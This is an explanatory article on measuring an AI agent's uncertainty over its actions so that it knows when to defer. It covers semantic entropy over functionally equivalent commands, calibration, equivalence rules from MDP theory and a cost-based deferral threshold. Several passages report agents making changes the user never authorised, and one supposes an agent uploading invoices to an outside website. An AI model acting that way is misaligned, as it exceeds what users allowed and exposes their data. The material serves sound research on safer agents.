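# Measuring an AI agent's uncertainty over its actions to decide when it should defer

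## Background: deferring, and the many forms of one action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as a chain of actions, observations and states. The state is the record of the exchange so far and the condition of the files or database the agent is working on. Software agents mostly act through tool calls, which are structured commands that make a program do something, such as send a message or edit a file. A robot's actions are movements, but the loop is the same. A run is everything an agent does and observes on one task, from the request to the end.

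At each step the agent can act on its own choice or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or a stronger model, or asking for help with it. The mildest form is the clarifying question, where the agent asks what the user wants and then carries on itself. Deferring takes up somebody's time, but acting wrongly can do far more harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives money transfers and data deletions as examples of tool calls that nobody can reverse, which is why a system has to gauge confidence before the call runs. To defer sensibly, an agent therefore needs a number, available before it acts, that tracks how likely its next action is to be right. Most methods for computing this number come from question answering, where a model gives one answer and stops. An agent, however, can carry out a single intention through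 many different commands, and a measure that treats these as rival choices gives high uncertainty where there is no real doubt.

### Ten commands, two effects

Suppose a user asks an agent, in December 2026, to archive last month's invoices. The invoices are files in a folder, with names that begin with the date, and October's are already archived. The model builds its command out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a different command each time. In this example, ten samples give ten different texts. One moves every file whose name begins with 2026-11. Another lists the files and moves them one at a time, a third is a short Python script, and a few differ only in a space or in the order of their arguments. Eight of the ten have the same, correct effect of moving November's invoices to the archive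 and changing nothing else. The other two also move December's invoices.

Entropy is the standard measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. If the ten commands are counted as separate texts, each has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. An agent that relied on this figure could not distinguish the invoice request from one that produced ten unrelated actions, and would ask for help with both. If the commands are grouped by effect, there are two possibilities with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. The remaining uncertainty is about whether this month's invoices move as well, which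 matters to the user.

Entropy over groups of equivalent samples goes by the name of semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for answers to questions, and their procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
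3. Add up the probabilities within each group, p(c) = Σ p(s) over the answers s in group c, and compute −Σ p(c) log p(c) over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues use the example of asking a model for the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over wordings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two answers, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 0.33.) The smaller model's groupings were fairly dependable. On 300 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one set of trivia questions and 95.5% for a set of questions about short passages.

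Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed for the third step. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes a discrete version, which uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, as in the invoice calculation above. The paper also shows how grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked a model for the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service, one sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The procedure put the year and the full date in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

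Real agents vary much as the invented one does. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents repeatedly on identical questions and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. Much of this variation can be harmless. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, had an agent in a simulated household put a salt shaker on a cabinet ten times. All ten runs succeeded, but only 44% of pairs of runs shared a first move, because five runs began with a look around the room and five went straight to a countertop.

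The opposite case also occurs, and it rules out the easy remedy of treating similar texts as the same. Take two of the possible commands for the invoices:

- `mv 2026-11* archive/`
- `mv 2026-1* archive/`

The two commands differ by one character. The first moves the files from November. The second, which the two faulty samples used, moves every file whose name begins with 2026-1, including those from December. A measure that grouped commands by how similar their text is would put the right and wrong ones together and hide the only uncertainty that matters. Actions must instead be grouped by functional equivalence, which holds when actions that differ in form do the same thing in the situation at hand. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress that equivalence depends on the situation, because the same call to an online service can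 have a different result once the environment has changed. Software built to compare the meaning of sentences does not identify functional equivalence, which can be defined at several levels.

### Two scores that need only one sample

Sampling ten commands at every step is expensive, and two cheaper scores compete with semantic entropy throughout the literature.

Sequence likelihood is the probability a model gives to the exact text it produced, which is the product of its token probabilities. It falls as the text gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, twelve tokens give 0.54 and a forty-token script gives 0.13, though the script may do the same thing to the invoices. Sequence likelihood also falls when several equivalent forms share the probability. If the model puts 0.8 on the correct effect and spreads it evenly over eight commands, each has a likelihood of only 0.1. Some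 researchers average the logarithms of the token probabilities to offset length, though Kuhn and colleagues see little theoretical justification for this correction. Ye and colleagues nevertheless found sequence likelihood no worse than semantic entropy on single tool calls, so these theoretical objections do not settle which score to use.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its action when the prompt asks for one. It takes almost no extra compute and works with any model, but the numbers tend to be inflated. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to produce high, round figures, and that the problem can grow over long runs. The number is also generated text, so it need not reflect the computation that produced the action.

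### Judging a score: ranking, calibration and risk

A hypothetical agent handled five requests and gave each action a confidence score before taking it. Somebody then checked which actions were right. The table sorts the requests by score. The fourth column holds a second score that ranks the requests in the same order but squeezes them all towards 1. The last two columns give the outcome if the agent acts on the request in that row and all those above it, and defers on the rest.

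| Request | Right? | Score | Squeezed score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 20% | 0% |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 | 40% | 0% |
| C | no | 0.70 | 0.97 | 60% | 33% |
| D | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 | 80% | 25% |
| E | no | 0.30 | 0.93 | 100% | 40% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Three correct cases and two incorrect ones make six pairs. Only the pair of D and C is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues tried thirty combinations of model and question set, and semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Uncertainty can be harder to measure in agents. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Oh and colleagues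 obtained values between 0.47 and 0.69 for token probabilities and stated confidence, and the lowest were no better than guessing. On other tasks, Ma and colleagues obtained averages of 0.769 for stated confidence and 0.811 for agreement between the actions of ten runs.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are well calibrated, nine in ten actions with a score of 0.9 are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups cases into bands of similar score and averages the gap between each band's mean score and its share of correct cases, weighting each band by its number of cases. If 60 actions score about 0.9 and 42 of them are right, the gap is 0.2. If another 40 score about 0.6 and 20 are right, the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error across all 100 actions is 0.16.

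The squeezed score ranks actions well but is badly calibrated. Its order is unchanged, so its AUROC is still 0.83, but its average is 0.97 even though only three actions in five were right. An agent told to defer below 0.9 would never defer. Labelled cases can repair this by locating the useful cut-off, which lies between 0.97 and 0.98. They would not help with a score of 0.6 for every request, which would be perfectly calibrated in this example but, as Lin and colleagues point out for constant scores in general, would give no idea which actions to trust.

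In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) scored GPT-5.1's runs on simulated household tasks by multiplying together the confidence the model stated at each step. The score ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but was poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.378. When Matsnev ignored the stated confidences and scored each run by the inverse of its length, the AUROC rose to 0.957. Short runs tended to succeed, and the original score had largely reflected the number of steps. Ye and colleagues computed sequence likelihood only from the tokens that carry meaning in a tool call, which improved calibration but left the ranking about the same.

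The risk-coverage curve is the most direct way to picture the choice of when to defer. Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and risk is the share of those that go wrong. The help rate is the share of cases on which it defers. In the table, the agent can act on 40% of requests without a mistake, but acting on all of them brings the risk to 40%. In between, the risk jumps and then dips because the agent is confident but wrong on C. A good score gives a curve that starts low and climbs steadily. Each point on the curve corresponds to a deferral threshold, the score below which the agent defers. The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with asking a question.

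### Agreement is not the probability of being right

The share of samples in a group, here eight out of ten for the archive command, estimates how often the model would choose that action, not how likely the action is to be correct. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.97. More samples would narrow that interval, but the share would still measure the model's behavior, while correctness depends on the task. Suppose the dates in the file names were due dates, and the model overlooked this in eight of the ten commands. The entropy would still be 0.72 bits, and if the model overlooked it in all ten, the entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to arbitrary errors, those that change from one sample to the next, and say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

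Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to exam questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, sampling fifty answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The error rate over all cases was 52%, so filtering for high agreement barely helped. Poor grouping of answers cannot explain this, because lettered options need no grouping. Agreement was a better filter for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step, with 28% of high-agreement answers wrong. These figures come from older models answering exam questions and will not carry over to current agents, but the pattern may well do so. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025)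 reports that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat stay as frequent or increase. On that evidence, repeated sampling would miss a rising share of the remaining mistakes.

Agreement between an agent's runs still helps predict whether it will succeed. In Mehta's experiments on questions that require facts from several documents, accuracy was 82–87% when an agent's runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Ma and colleagues found a positive link between agreement and success on all nine pairings of model and benchmark, though the link was weak in simulated online shopping, where runs agreed closely on some tasks that the agent never solved. It is therefore reasonable to use an agreement score as a ranking and to rely on labelled outcomes to convert it into a probability.

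### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

The 0.72 bits in the invoice example came from two commands that mistakenly used too loose a pattern. Asking the user whether December's invoices should move as well would waste their time, since the request already rules it out. Listing the matching files before moving them would expose the mistake. The entropy would also be 0.72 bits if the commands differed because "last month's invoices" is ambiguous, with eight going by the date printed on the invoice and two by the date it arrived. In that case, no amount of checking would help, but a short question to the user would settle the matter.

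Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call the second kind underspecification. They write the probability of an output as a sum over the tasks the user may have in mind, each weighted by how likely it is given the request. Spread in the total can come from the weights or from the model's behaviour once the task is fixed. They cite a finding that 56% of test questions from a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. They argue that more training cannot remove this uncertainty, because only the user has the missing information. The older division into epistemic uncertainty (which more knowledge would reduce) and aleatoric uncertainty (which cannot be reduced) fits badly here, since the uncertainty in an ambiguous request is irreducible only until the agent asks about it. Oh and colleagues likewise give the initial request its own term in an agent's total uncertainty, alongside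 terms for each action and each observation from a tool or user.

Matsnev turns the distinction into a procedure in which the model writes two numbers at every step, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty ranges from 0, when the request has only one possible reading, through 0.5, when at least one detail is open, to 1, when critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask a clarifying question. The separate number is useful because entropy over effects can be zero even when the request is ambiguous. If all ten sampled commands use the printed date but the user meant the date of arrival, the samples agree, and only examining the request itself could reveal the ambiguity.

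## Theory: when two actions count as the same

The ten archive commands fell into two groups because the example included a description of what each one did. In practice, an agent needs a rule for deciding when two actions are the same. The table lists six such rules, ordered roughly from the finest, which treats almost all actions as different, to the coarsest.

| Two actions are the same if they share | How to check | What the rule wrongly separates | What the rule wrongly merges |
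|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Compare the strings | Commands that differ only in a space or a quotation mark | One command used in two situations where its effect differs |
| Syntax tree | Parse both and compare, ignoring argument order | A single move command and a script that moves the same files one by one | Calls in which argument order matters |
| Outputs on test inputs | Run both on the same inputs | Programs with several right outputs, such as random identifiers | Programs that differ on an untested input, or in effects other than output |
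| State of the world afterwards | Run both from copies of one state and compare files, records and settings | Records that differ only in a timestamp | Actions that differ in what they read, sent or cost |
| Task result | Check the conditions that define success | Different results that would please the user equally | A clean success and a success with unrequested changes |
| Acceptability to the user | Ask the user, or consult a list of permitted changes | A permitted change and a welcome one that the list omits | Actions with a difference that the user has not noticed |

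Comparing texts or syntax trees requires only the written action. A parser turns a tool call into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the function's name and each argument's name and value but drops the spacing. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used these trees to mark tool calls right or wrong, and Ye and colleagues adapted the method to group samples. Ye and colleagues had first tried a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, but it did worse than comparing exact text. They say this is because implication between sentences is the wrong relation for structured commands. Ignoring argument order is safe only if every argument has a name, because in a command like `cp a b` the order decides which file overwrites the other.

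Execution-based methods test whether two actions are equivalent by running both and comparing their outputs or the states they leave behind. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a program y as a function f_y from inputs to outputs, and defines y and y′ as functionally equivalent if f_y(i) = f_y′(i) for every possible input i. In practice, the researchers run each program on a fixed list of test inputs and group programs whose outputs match on all of them. This suits code that returns a value, but many tool calls matter for what they change. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents in simulated customer service, therefore compares databases. A run succeeds only if it leaves the database identical to a reference copy and gives the customer the required information. The researchers wrote each task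 so that only one final database could be right, which is seldom true of ordinary requests.

Under outcome-based equivalence, two whole plans or runs count as the same if they reach the same task-relevant result. What counts as the result is a choice. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, has five criteria: the final database, conditions on the final status, statements about the conversation, information the agent had to pass on, and the presence of particular actions. A run that restored a customer's phone service by an unexpected route could meet a condition on the final status but fail a check for particular actions.

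The six rules can't be ranked from strictest to loosest. Two calls with the same text have the same tree, and in a deterministic system they lead to the same final state if they start from the same state. But two programs can return the same output even though only one of them deletes a file. A user may object to only one of two runs that produced the same result, or be equally happy with two different results.

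### Merging groups can only lower entropy

Suppose two groups of samples have probabilities p and q, both above zero. They contribute −p log p − q log q to the entropy when kept apart and −(p + q) log(p + q) when merged. The merged contribution equals −p log(p + q) − q log(p + q), which is smaller because log(p + q) is larger than both log p and log q. If one group has probability zero, merging leaves the entropy unchanged. Any coarser grouping is a series of such merges, so it can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged.

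Merging actions into a group removes the uncertainty about which member of the group the agent would choose. For the invoices, grouping ten texts by effect lowered the entropy from 3.32 to 0.72 bits. The 2.6 bits removed were the uncertainty about which of the eight correct commands the agent would choose (0.8 × log₂ 8 = 2.4) and which of the two faulty ones (0.2 × log₂ 2 = 0.2). Neither choice matters, because the commands within each group have the same effect. But if commands counted as the same whenever they left November's invoices in the archive, all ten would form one group, the entropy would be zero, and the agent might move December's invoices without asking.

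Low entropy is therefore no evidence that actions were grouped correctly. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that a model built to compare sentences put nearly all generated programs, both correct and incorrect, into a single group. Wrongly splitting equivalent actions can lead the agent to ask a needless question, while wrongly merging different ones can let a mistake go unnoticed. When an action is hard to undo, this difference is a reason to prefer the finer of two plausible grouping rules.

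### What a matching final state can hide

Moving a file, and copying it before deleting the original, look like two forms of one action. Take these commands, with all the files on one disk:

- `mv 2026-11* archive/`
- `cp 2026-11* archive/; rm 2026-11*`

If the disk has space, `mv` and `cp` followed by `rm` both leave November's invoices only in the archive, though the copies may have new timestamps. If the disk is full, `mv` still works because it only renames the files. `cp` fails, but `rm` still deletes the originals because the shell runs the command after a semicolon even if the one before it failed. Comparing the two actions only on a disk with free space would therefore count a safe command as the same as one that can destroy the invoices. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` would prevent the loss, because `rm` would then run only if the copy succeeded.

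Unrequested changes are a more common difference. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Much of this figure comes from ambiguous requests, which had no goal conditions, so no run could fail the goal, and any change made before asking the user counted as unauthorised. On the 156 unambiguous tasks the share was 4.1%. That is still a substantial number of runs, and a rule based on the task result would count them as the same as runs with no unauthorised changes.

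A stricter comparison of states catches many of these cases. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate old office software, requires the intended change and no unexpected change to the files, database rows or application state it monitors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also checks for duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. How a value is stored can matter too. In *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent asked to turn off an email autoreply chose the right account and the right tool and reported success, but the stored setting was wrong, and only a check sensitive to data types revealed the error.

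Even a complete comparison of databases misses anything the databases don't record. An agent could upload the invoices to an outside website to read their dates, then file them correctly. The folders would look the same as after a local search, but a third party would have the documents. The agent could also reach the same state after hundreds of paid requests instead of one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) acknowledges that checking only the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. In a customer service example from Yao and colleagues, an agent may return an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules even though the final database is correct.

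An agent that does nothing can also match the correct final database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the database should stay as it was. Comparing databases cannot distinguish an agent that explains the refusal from one that does nothing.

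To judge whether two actions are equally reversible, we have to compare what people could still recover after each. Deleting a file and moving it to a recycle bin both remove it from its folder, but only the second is easy to undo. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares data, access rights, settings and retention periods before and after each trial, then attempts a recovery with the database's own tools. Its main measure is the data still missing or altered after that attempt. A check to score leaks of protected records into the agent's output was planned but not built.

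The description of an effect can include such differences, alongside messages sent, data disclosed and money spent. Each addition can split groups of actions and raise the entropy. With enough additions, every action is unique again, since no two commands take exactly the same time. Someone has to decide which differences matter, based on the user's interests as much as on the software.

### When merging loses nothing

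Research on planning defines precisely when merging is harmless. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The value of an action is the expected sum of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that merges states to produce a smaller model whose solution also solves the original.

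The usual criterion for merging states is bisimulation. Under the definition that *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) takes from Givan, Dean and Greig, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This definition is circular, but one can find the groups by starting with all states in one group, splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching the current groups, and repeating until nothing splits.

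Bisimulation merges states but matches actions by name. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to pairs of a state and an action. Their homomorphism is a map f from states to abstract states, together with a map g_s for each state s from its actions to abstract actions. It must satisfy two conditions, in which R′ and P′ belong to the smaller model:

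- R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)
- P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

Merged pairs therefore earn the same reward and have the same chance of reaching each group of states. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a square grid with its goal in one corner. A step east from one cell and a step north from the mirror-image cell both bring the agent one step closer, so the two pairs merge although the directions differ. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation if the map has to keep the names of actions.

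Ravindran and Barto prove by induction on the number of steps considered that merged pairs have equal optimal value. For a single step, the value is the reward, which the first condition makes equal. If the values agree over m − 1 steps, the second condition makes the expected future value equal, so the values agree over m steps. They also prove that dividing each abstract action's probability, in any proportions, among the actions that map to it turns an optimal policy for the small model into one for the original.

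That last point justifies computing entropy over groups of actions. The eight correct archive commands have a probability of 0.1 each, but any other division of the total 0.8 among them would be equally useful to the user. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) cites a later result that a policy carried over in this way keeps its value whether or not it is optimal. This matters because language-model agents do not act optimally, so a theorem about optimal policies alone would be of limited use here.

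The guarantee covers only what the model includes. If neither the states nor the rewards record who has read the invoices, a homomorphism may merge the local search with the upload. The conditions also require exact equality. If the disk is full one time in a thousand and the agent cannot see this, `mv` still always archives the invoices, but copying and then deleting archives them with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses them. The two actions are therefore not equivalent.

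Ferns and colleagues consider exact equality too strict, because people estimate these probabilities from data and a tiny change in an estimate can split a group. They replace the yes-or-no relation between states with a distance:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

Here c_R and c_T are weights. K is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution over next states into the other, where moving probability between two states counts as the amount moved times their distance d. The same K can compare two actions. For the two ways of archiving, it is 0.001 times the distance between having the invoices and having lost them. Distances are at most 1, so K is at most 0.001, and a tolerance of 0.01 would treat the two commands as the same. That might be reasonable for one folder of replaceable files, but an agent that ran the riskier command a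 thousand times a day would lose a folder about once a day.

A tolerance also doesn't define unique groups. Action A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are too far apart, so the groups depend on where the procedure starts. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proved that finding the smallest model equivalent within a tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. There are also useful ways to simplify a model besides homomorphisms. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a broader class for planning at several levels of detail, which includes every homomorphism and bisimulation, along with some models that have neither.

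### Why tests only approximate equivalence

Even-Dar and Mansour give an efficient algorithm for deciding exactly whether two Markov decision processes are equivalent when a table lists every state and probability. Programs come without such a table, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of them. Suppose command A archives the invoices, while command B first runs a program P and then archives them, where P can be any program that doesn't touch the invoices. A and B have the same effect exactly when P finishes. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Bouchard and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which extends this impossibility to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

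The theorem does not rule out methods that work on particular programs. Short tool calls from a fixed list are often easy to compare, and a time limit handles programs that never finish, though it can misjudge slow ones. The harder practical problem is the number of possible inputs. If two programs differ on a fraction d of inputs, the probability that N randomly drawn inputs all miss the difference is (1 − d)^N. Ten tests miss a difference on 5% of inputs about 60% of the time. Catching a difference on 1% of inputs with 95% probability takes about 300 tests.

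Badly chosen test inputs can make different programs look the same. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a common neural network function that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every test input is negative, relu matches a program that always returns zero, no matter how many tests one runs. They found that inadequate random testing had inflated scores on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, by 31 percentage points.

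Symbolic execution avoids choosing particular inputs by running a program on variables that stand for any input. It records the conditions under which the program takes each path. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) groups two programs together if these records match. Because program equivalence is undecidable in general, the method follows each path only to a fixed depth. It could therefore miss a fault that appears on the hundredth file in a loop.

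Tests can also separate programs that are equally good. This happened in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) on larger tasks that involved side effects, random operations or several valid outputs. For those tasks, the paper grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied instead of by their exact outputs. Its uncertainty score also accounts for how much the groups differ. The score is the sum of pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ over pairs of groups, where dᵢⱼ is, in the simplest case, the share of test inputs on which the two groups disagree.

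Suppose the two archive patterns moved different files in three of ten test folders. The score would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048, compared with 0.16 if they disagreed in all ten. This is a poor fit for agents because the share of disagreements does not measure harm. A command that wipes the archive in one folder out of ten would be rated closer to the correct one than a command that always adds a harmless log file.

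Unlike a programmer, an agent needs its action to work only in the current state, not on every possible input, so running each candidate once from a faithful copy of that state may be enough to show whether they are equivalent. The result holds only for that state. On 30 November, `2026-11*` and `2026-1*` select the same files, because October's invoices are already in the archive and December's have yet to arrive. A day later, the patterns may select different files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* similarly varied the surroundings of a request and found that models made unauthorised changes in 22% of runs when the target belonged to a larger structure, such as a recurring series or an email thread, and in 9% when it stood alone.

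The agent may also be unable to see the part of the state that matters, such as free disk space. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares bisimulation with trace equivalence. Two states are trace equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations from both. How the two relations are connected depends on how much the agent can observe. A careful test would run the candidate actions in several states that fit what the agent has seen, including one with a full disk.

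### Finding out what an irreversible action does

Execution-based equivalence requires running the candidate actions, but an agent cannot make ten payments to see which ones have the same effect. It has to predict their effects, and each prediction method adds its own errors.

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the files, database or computer where every candidate action can start from the same state. It gives the most direct evidence of whether two actions have the same effect, but the copy may be out of date and usually has no connection to other people's mailboxes or to a bank. The software that compares states can also fail. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that replayed the reference solution in the agent's own database and never restored it. The test software then found the reference state in that database and passed an agent that had only said goodbye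 and changed nothing. If the same fault occurred when grouping actions, it would put every candidate in one group.

In a dry run, the program that would carry out the action previews it, for example by listing the files that a pattern matches. Many databases can carry out a change provisionally and then cancel it. Previews use the real data, so they would reveal the December invoices. But the data can change before the real action, and cancelling a database change does not recall an email that it triggered. Many online services offer no preview.

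A simulator replaces the real system with rules that people have written. In τ-bench, for example, each tool is a short Python function that changes an invented database in a predictable way. Such rules run quickly and give repeatable results, but they are wrong wherever the real system is more complicated. A robot simulator with inaccurate friction settings may predict that two ways of gripping a glass have the same result when one of them would actually drop it.

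A learned world model predicts the next state from records of earlier states and actions. It can cover behaviour that nobody has written rules for, but its training data contains few examples of rare failures. Its errors also build up over a long plan because each prediction starts from the last. A general language model can also serve as the world model. Yao and colleagues describe ToolEmu, an earlier system in which language models emulate the tools to expose risky behaviour.

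A model judge can compare the candidates directly, without predicting the states they lead to. Bouchard and colleagues asked a language model whether two pieces of code would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. This method needs no sandbox or access to private data, but the judge can split equivalent candidates or merge different ones. In their checks, wrong splits were more common than wrong merges. A judge similar to the agent's own model may also make the same errors. If neither accounts for `2026-1*` including December, the judge will merge the faulty commands with the correct ones.

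A copy or simulation tends to make different actions look alike when it omits something that distinguishes their effects, such as a full disk or an outside recipient. Irrelevant variation, such as new timestamps and random identifiers, makes equivalent actions look different. Removing this variation is routine programming, but omissions are harder to find because the actions appear to match, which gives no reason to suspect an error.

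Bouchard and colleagues prefer execution where a reliable environment exists. They also suggest combining methods by having a judge propose the groups and using selected tests to check the doubtful cases. When an action is irreversible and nobody can preview it, it is more cautious to treat candidates as different unless there is evidence that they are equivalent. This raises the entropy, so the agent asks more questions. Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by choosing a reversible form of the action, such as moving files to a recycle bin or saving a payment as a draft.

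## Theory: when deferring is worth its cost

Grouping the archive commands by effect gives the largest group a share of 0.8. Whether that is enough to act on depends on what a mistake and a question would each cost. Suppose that asking costs c_l, which is mostly a person's time, and that a wrong action costs a larger amount, c_w. Suppose also that a right action costs nothing and that asking always leads to the right action. If the agent's choice is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while asking costs c_l for certain. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to a deferral threshold:

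p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify a doubtful input (the reject option). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restate the rule for language-model agents and prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a question. If a mistake is four times as costly as a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and if it is fifty times as costly, the threshold is 0.98.

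### The invoice request at two cost ratios

Suppose for now that the 0.8 is a calibrated probability of being right. The table sets the cost of a question at 1 and compares the 0.8 with the share of any one exact text, which is 0.1 because all ten texts differ.

| Figure used as p | Cost of acting at ratio 4 | Decision | Cost of acting at ratio 50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect, 0.8 | 0.8 | Act | 10 | Ask |
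| Share of one exact text, 0.1 | 3.6 | Ask | 45 | Ask |

If the agent uses the share of the effect as its score, it asks only when a mistake costs more than five times as much as a question. That might be true of deleting the invoices, but not of moving them to a folder when the user can easily move them back. If it uses the share of one text, it asks whenever a mistake costs more than 1.11 times as much as a question, which is almost always. Lowering the threshold would not help, because ten unrelated actions would get the same score.

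The rule uses the probability that the chosen action is right, not the entropy. With only two groups, each entropy corresponds to one value of the larger share, so a threshold of 0.75 on the share is equivalent to one of 0.81 bits on the entropy. With more groups, the same largest share can give different entropies. If the largest group has a share of 0.8 and a single other group has 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits, but if ten other groups have 0.02 each, it is 1.39 bits. The chance of a mistake is 20% in both cases, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the agent should make the same decision in both.

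Mistakes are rarely all equally bad. The expected loss from acting is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its loss. Suppose a command is right with probability 0.8, leaves some tidying up with probability 0.19 and destroys the folder with probability 0.01. If asking a question and tidying up each have a loss of 1, and destroying the folder has a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from acting is 0.19 + 10 = 10.19. Nearly all of this comes from the rarest outcome, so merging a small destructive group into a harmless one can do a lot of damage.

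### Errors in the probability and in the costs

The rule depends heavily on the assumption that the shares are calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent that overestimates every probability by the same amount μ. It behaves as if its threshold were lower by μ, and its expected cost rises with the size of the error in either direction. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 0.98, so an agent that is right 95% of the time but reports 0.99 will act. Its expected cost is then 2.5, whereas asking a question would have cost 1. At a ratio of 4, the same error is harmless because 0.95 and 0.99 are both above the threshold of 0.75.

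High cost ratios therefore require more precision than sampling can easily provide. Even if all ten sampled commands have the same effect, the model might still choose another effect more than a quarter of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the model chooses an effect at least 98% of the time takes about 150 samples, all in agreement. Those samples would still measure only agreement, not correctness, so a threshold of 0.98 also requires labelled outcomes.

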